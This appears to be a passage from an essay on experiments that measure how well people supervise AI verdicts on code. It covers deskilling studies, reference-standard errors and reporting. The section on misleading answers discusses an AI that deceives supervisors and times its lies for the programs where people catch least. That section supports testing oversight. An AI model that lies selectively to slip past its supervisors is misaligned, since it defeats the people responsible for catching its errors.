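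The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Sánchez lists time trends, season and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against blaming AI alone. Adjusting for patients' age and sex left the fall almost unchanged, but this adjustment can't account for everything that differed between the periods. The fall was 15.1 points among the five women endoscopists and a non-significant 2.9 points among the 14 men.

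In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably handles one part of a task, doctors may shift their attention to the other parts. They think this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong, and they recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own work "hypothesis-generating".

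A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI and in 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjustment. The confidence interval for the experienced group still includes a fall of about 5 percentage points.

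The two studies measured different baselines. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using the AI. If so, the risk is greatest in experiments where people alternate between working with and without AI, which is another reason to keep the developers in separate arms. To look for lasting effects, the researchers could give every group a few programs to work on without AI at the start and end.

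Separate arms can't undo participants' existing habits. Developers who use AI at work every day may already be worse at reviewing code alone than they used to be. The human-alone arm then measures today's developers without their usual tools, so researchers should report how much participants normally use AI.

### Finding the right answer without a better expert

If no experts know more than the model, the researchers need another source of correct verdicts.

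For code, the two verdicts need different evidence. A single input that produces the wrong output proves that a program doesn't meet the specification, and anyone can confirm this by running the program on that input. Showing that a program does meet the specification requires a proof covering every possible input. Software called a proof checker can verify each step, even if no person could have found the proof. But the proof applies to a formal version of the specification, and the checker wouldn't catch a mistake in translating the written one. Requiring this evidence also limits the experiment to programs with a known proof or failing input, which people may find easier to judge than other programs.

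Researchers can also plant a fault in a program and confirm it with a failing input. The correct verdict is then certainly "no", even if the program contains other faults that nobody has noticed. The correct verdict on unaltered programs is less certain, because they may contain unnoticed faults too. Planted faults may also differ from natural ones, so the AI's accuracy on them may be a poor estimate of its accuracy in ordinary use.

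Researchers can score other tasks only once the outcome is known. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* scored readers by whether the patient had cancer within two years of the scan, which no radiologist could have known for certain when reading it. Researchers can score forecasts and engineering predictions the same way. But the outcome may arrive after the model is obsolete, and a sound judgement can have an unlucky result. Some decisions also prevent an outcome from being observed, as when a judge denies bail, and using only the observed outcomes can introduce what the FDA calls verification bias.

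Even a small error rate in the reference standard matters when the AI is very accurate. Suppose the reference standard is wrong on 2% of the 2,000 programs, independently of the AI:

| | Programs |
|---|---|
| Real AI errors that the reference standard identifies | 98 |
| Right AI verdicts that it marks as wrong | 38 |
| Apparent AI errors | 136 |

More than a quarter of the apparent errors are then correct verdicts. People who catch 50% of the AI's errors and reject 3% of its correct verdicts would appear to catch only 37% of its errors. Oversampling makes this worse because it fills the test set with the programs on which the reference standard is least reliable. The researchers should therefore check every apparent AI error by a second method before using it, and should also check a random sample of the programs on which the AI and the reference standard agree.

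### Honest mistakes and misleading answers

The AI made the 100 errors in the test set while trying to answer correctly. A supervisor may also face an AI that knows the right verdict and argues for the wrong one. Recchia and colleagues warn that people in their first study often succeeded by finding contradictions, a method that would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

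To test this, the researchers can instruct the AI to defend the wrong verdict on programs it judged correctly, and give these answers to a separate group. They shouldn't average the result with the catch rate for honest mistakes, because nobody knows how often a deployed model would mislead its supervisors. Supervisors who catch an AI that lies on instruction may still miss the lies of one that has its own reasons for lying.

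A deceptive AI could also choose when to lie. Suppose people catch 50% of misleading answers on average, and the rate varies between programs along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the AI lied only about the tenth of programs on which people do worst, they would catch about 15% of its lies. Researchers can estimate this lower rate by letting the AI choose the programs, or by reporting the catch rate for the hardest programs separately. If they report it separately, researchers should use half of the participants to identify the hardest programs and the other half to measure the catch rate. Otherwise, some programs would count as hard only because participants were unlucky on them, and the measured catch rate would be too low.

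### When a person has to review the work anyway

Sometimes a law, a contract or distrust of the model requires a person to approve each answer. The AI alone is then not an option, even if it scores higher, but measuring it still shows how much the review lowers accuracy. If critique scores 94.65% and the AI alone 95%, the review adds a net of about 3.5 errors per 1,000 programs, even though people catch half of the errors the AI would have made. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on which errors people catch and which they introduce. Rejecting a working program may waste an afternoon, while approving a faulty one could cause a serious accident.

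Researchers can then look for the cheapest form of review that is reliable enough. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that an organisation first state the reliability it needs, then use one set of cases to find the cheapest rule for involving people that meets it, such as a confidence router. The organisation then freezes that rule and tests it on new cases, to guard against a rule that only happened to suit the first set.

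They tried the procedure with 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. Two systems had almost the same accuracy alone, 72.8% for GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Sonnet 5. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. An AI-alone score therefore doesn't show how much human work an AI requires.

Chatrath and colleagues note that researchers can compare such rules by replaying saved results when people see only finished answers. Researchers have to run each rule when a person steps in while the AI is still working. Even with finished answers, a replay needs a realistic figure for reviewers' accuracy. The critique and plain-access arms would supply one for full review, but people who receive only doubtful cases may behave differently.

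### What to report

Two medical reporting guidelines cover much of what readers would need to know. Under CONSORT-AI, published in 2020 for randomised trials, researchers should report the AI's version, how it received its input, how much skill its users needed, how its output entered into decisions, and any analysis of its errors. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers early studies of decision support in real clinical use. It adds items on how closely users followed the intended procedure, how often they agreed with the AI, and how their performance changed as they gained experience. Lam and colleagues found that only 19 of the 39 earlier trials described how the AI had been developed.

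Researchers should also report the exact prompts, the time and tools in each arm, the source of the correct verdicts and the share of AI errors in the test set. Before collecting data, they should register the main comparisons, the non-inferiority margin and the rules for excluding participants.

Experimenters should save every AI answer that participants saw, and publish each verdict with anonymous codes for the person and the program, the person's confidence, and whether the AI was right. Other researchers could then recalculate every baseline in the design. They could also reweight the results for a different AI error rate, if they assume that people would behave the same way at that rate.
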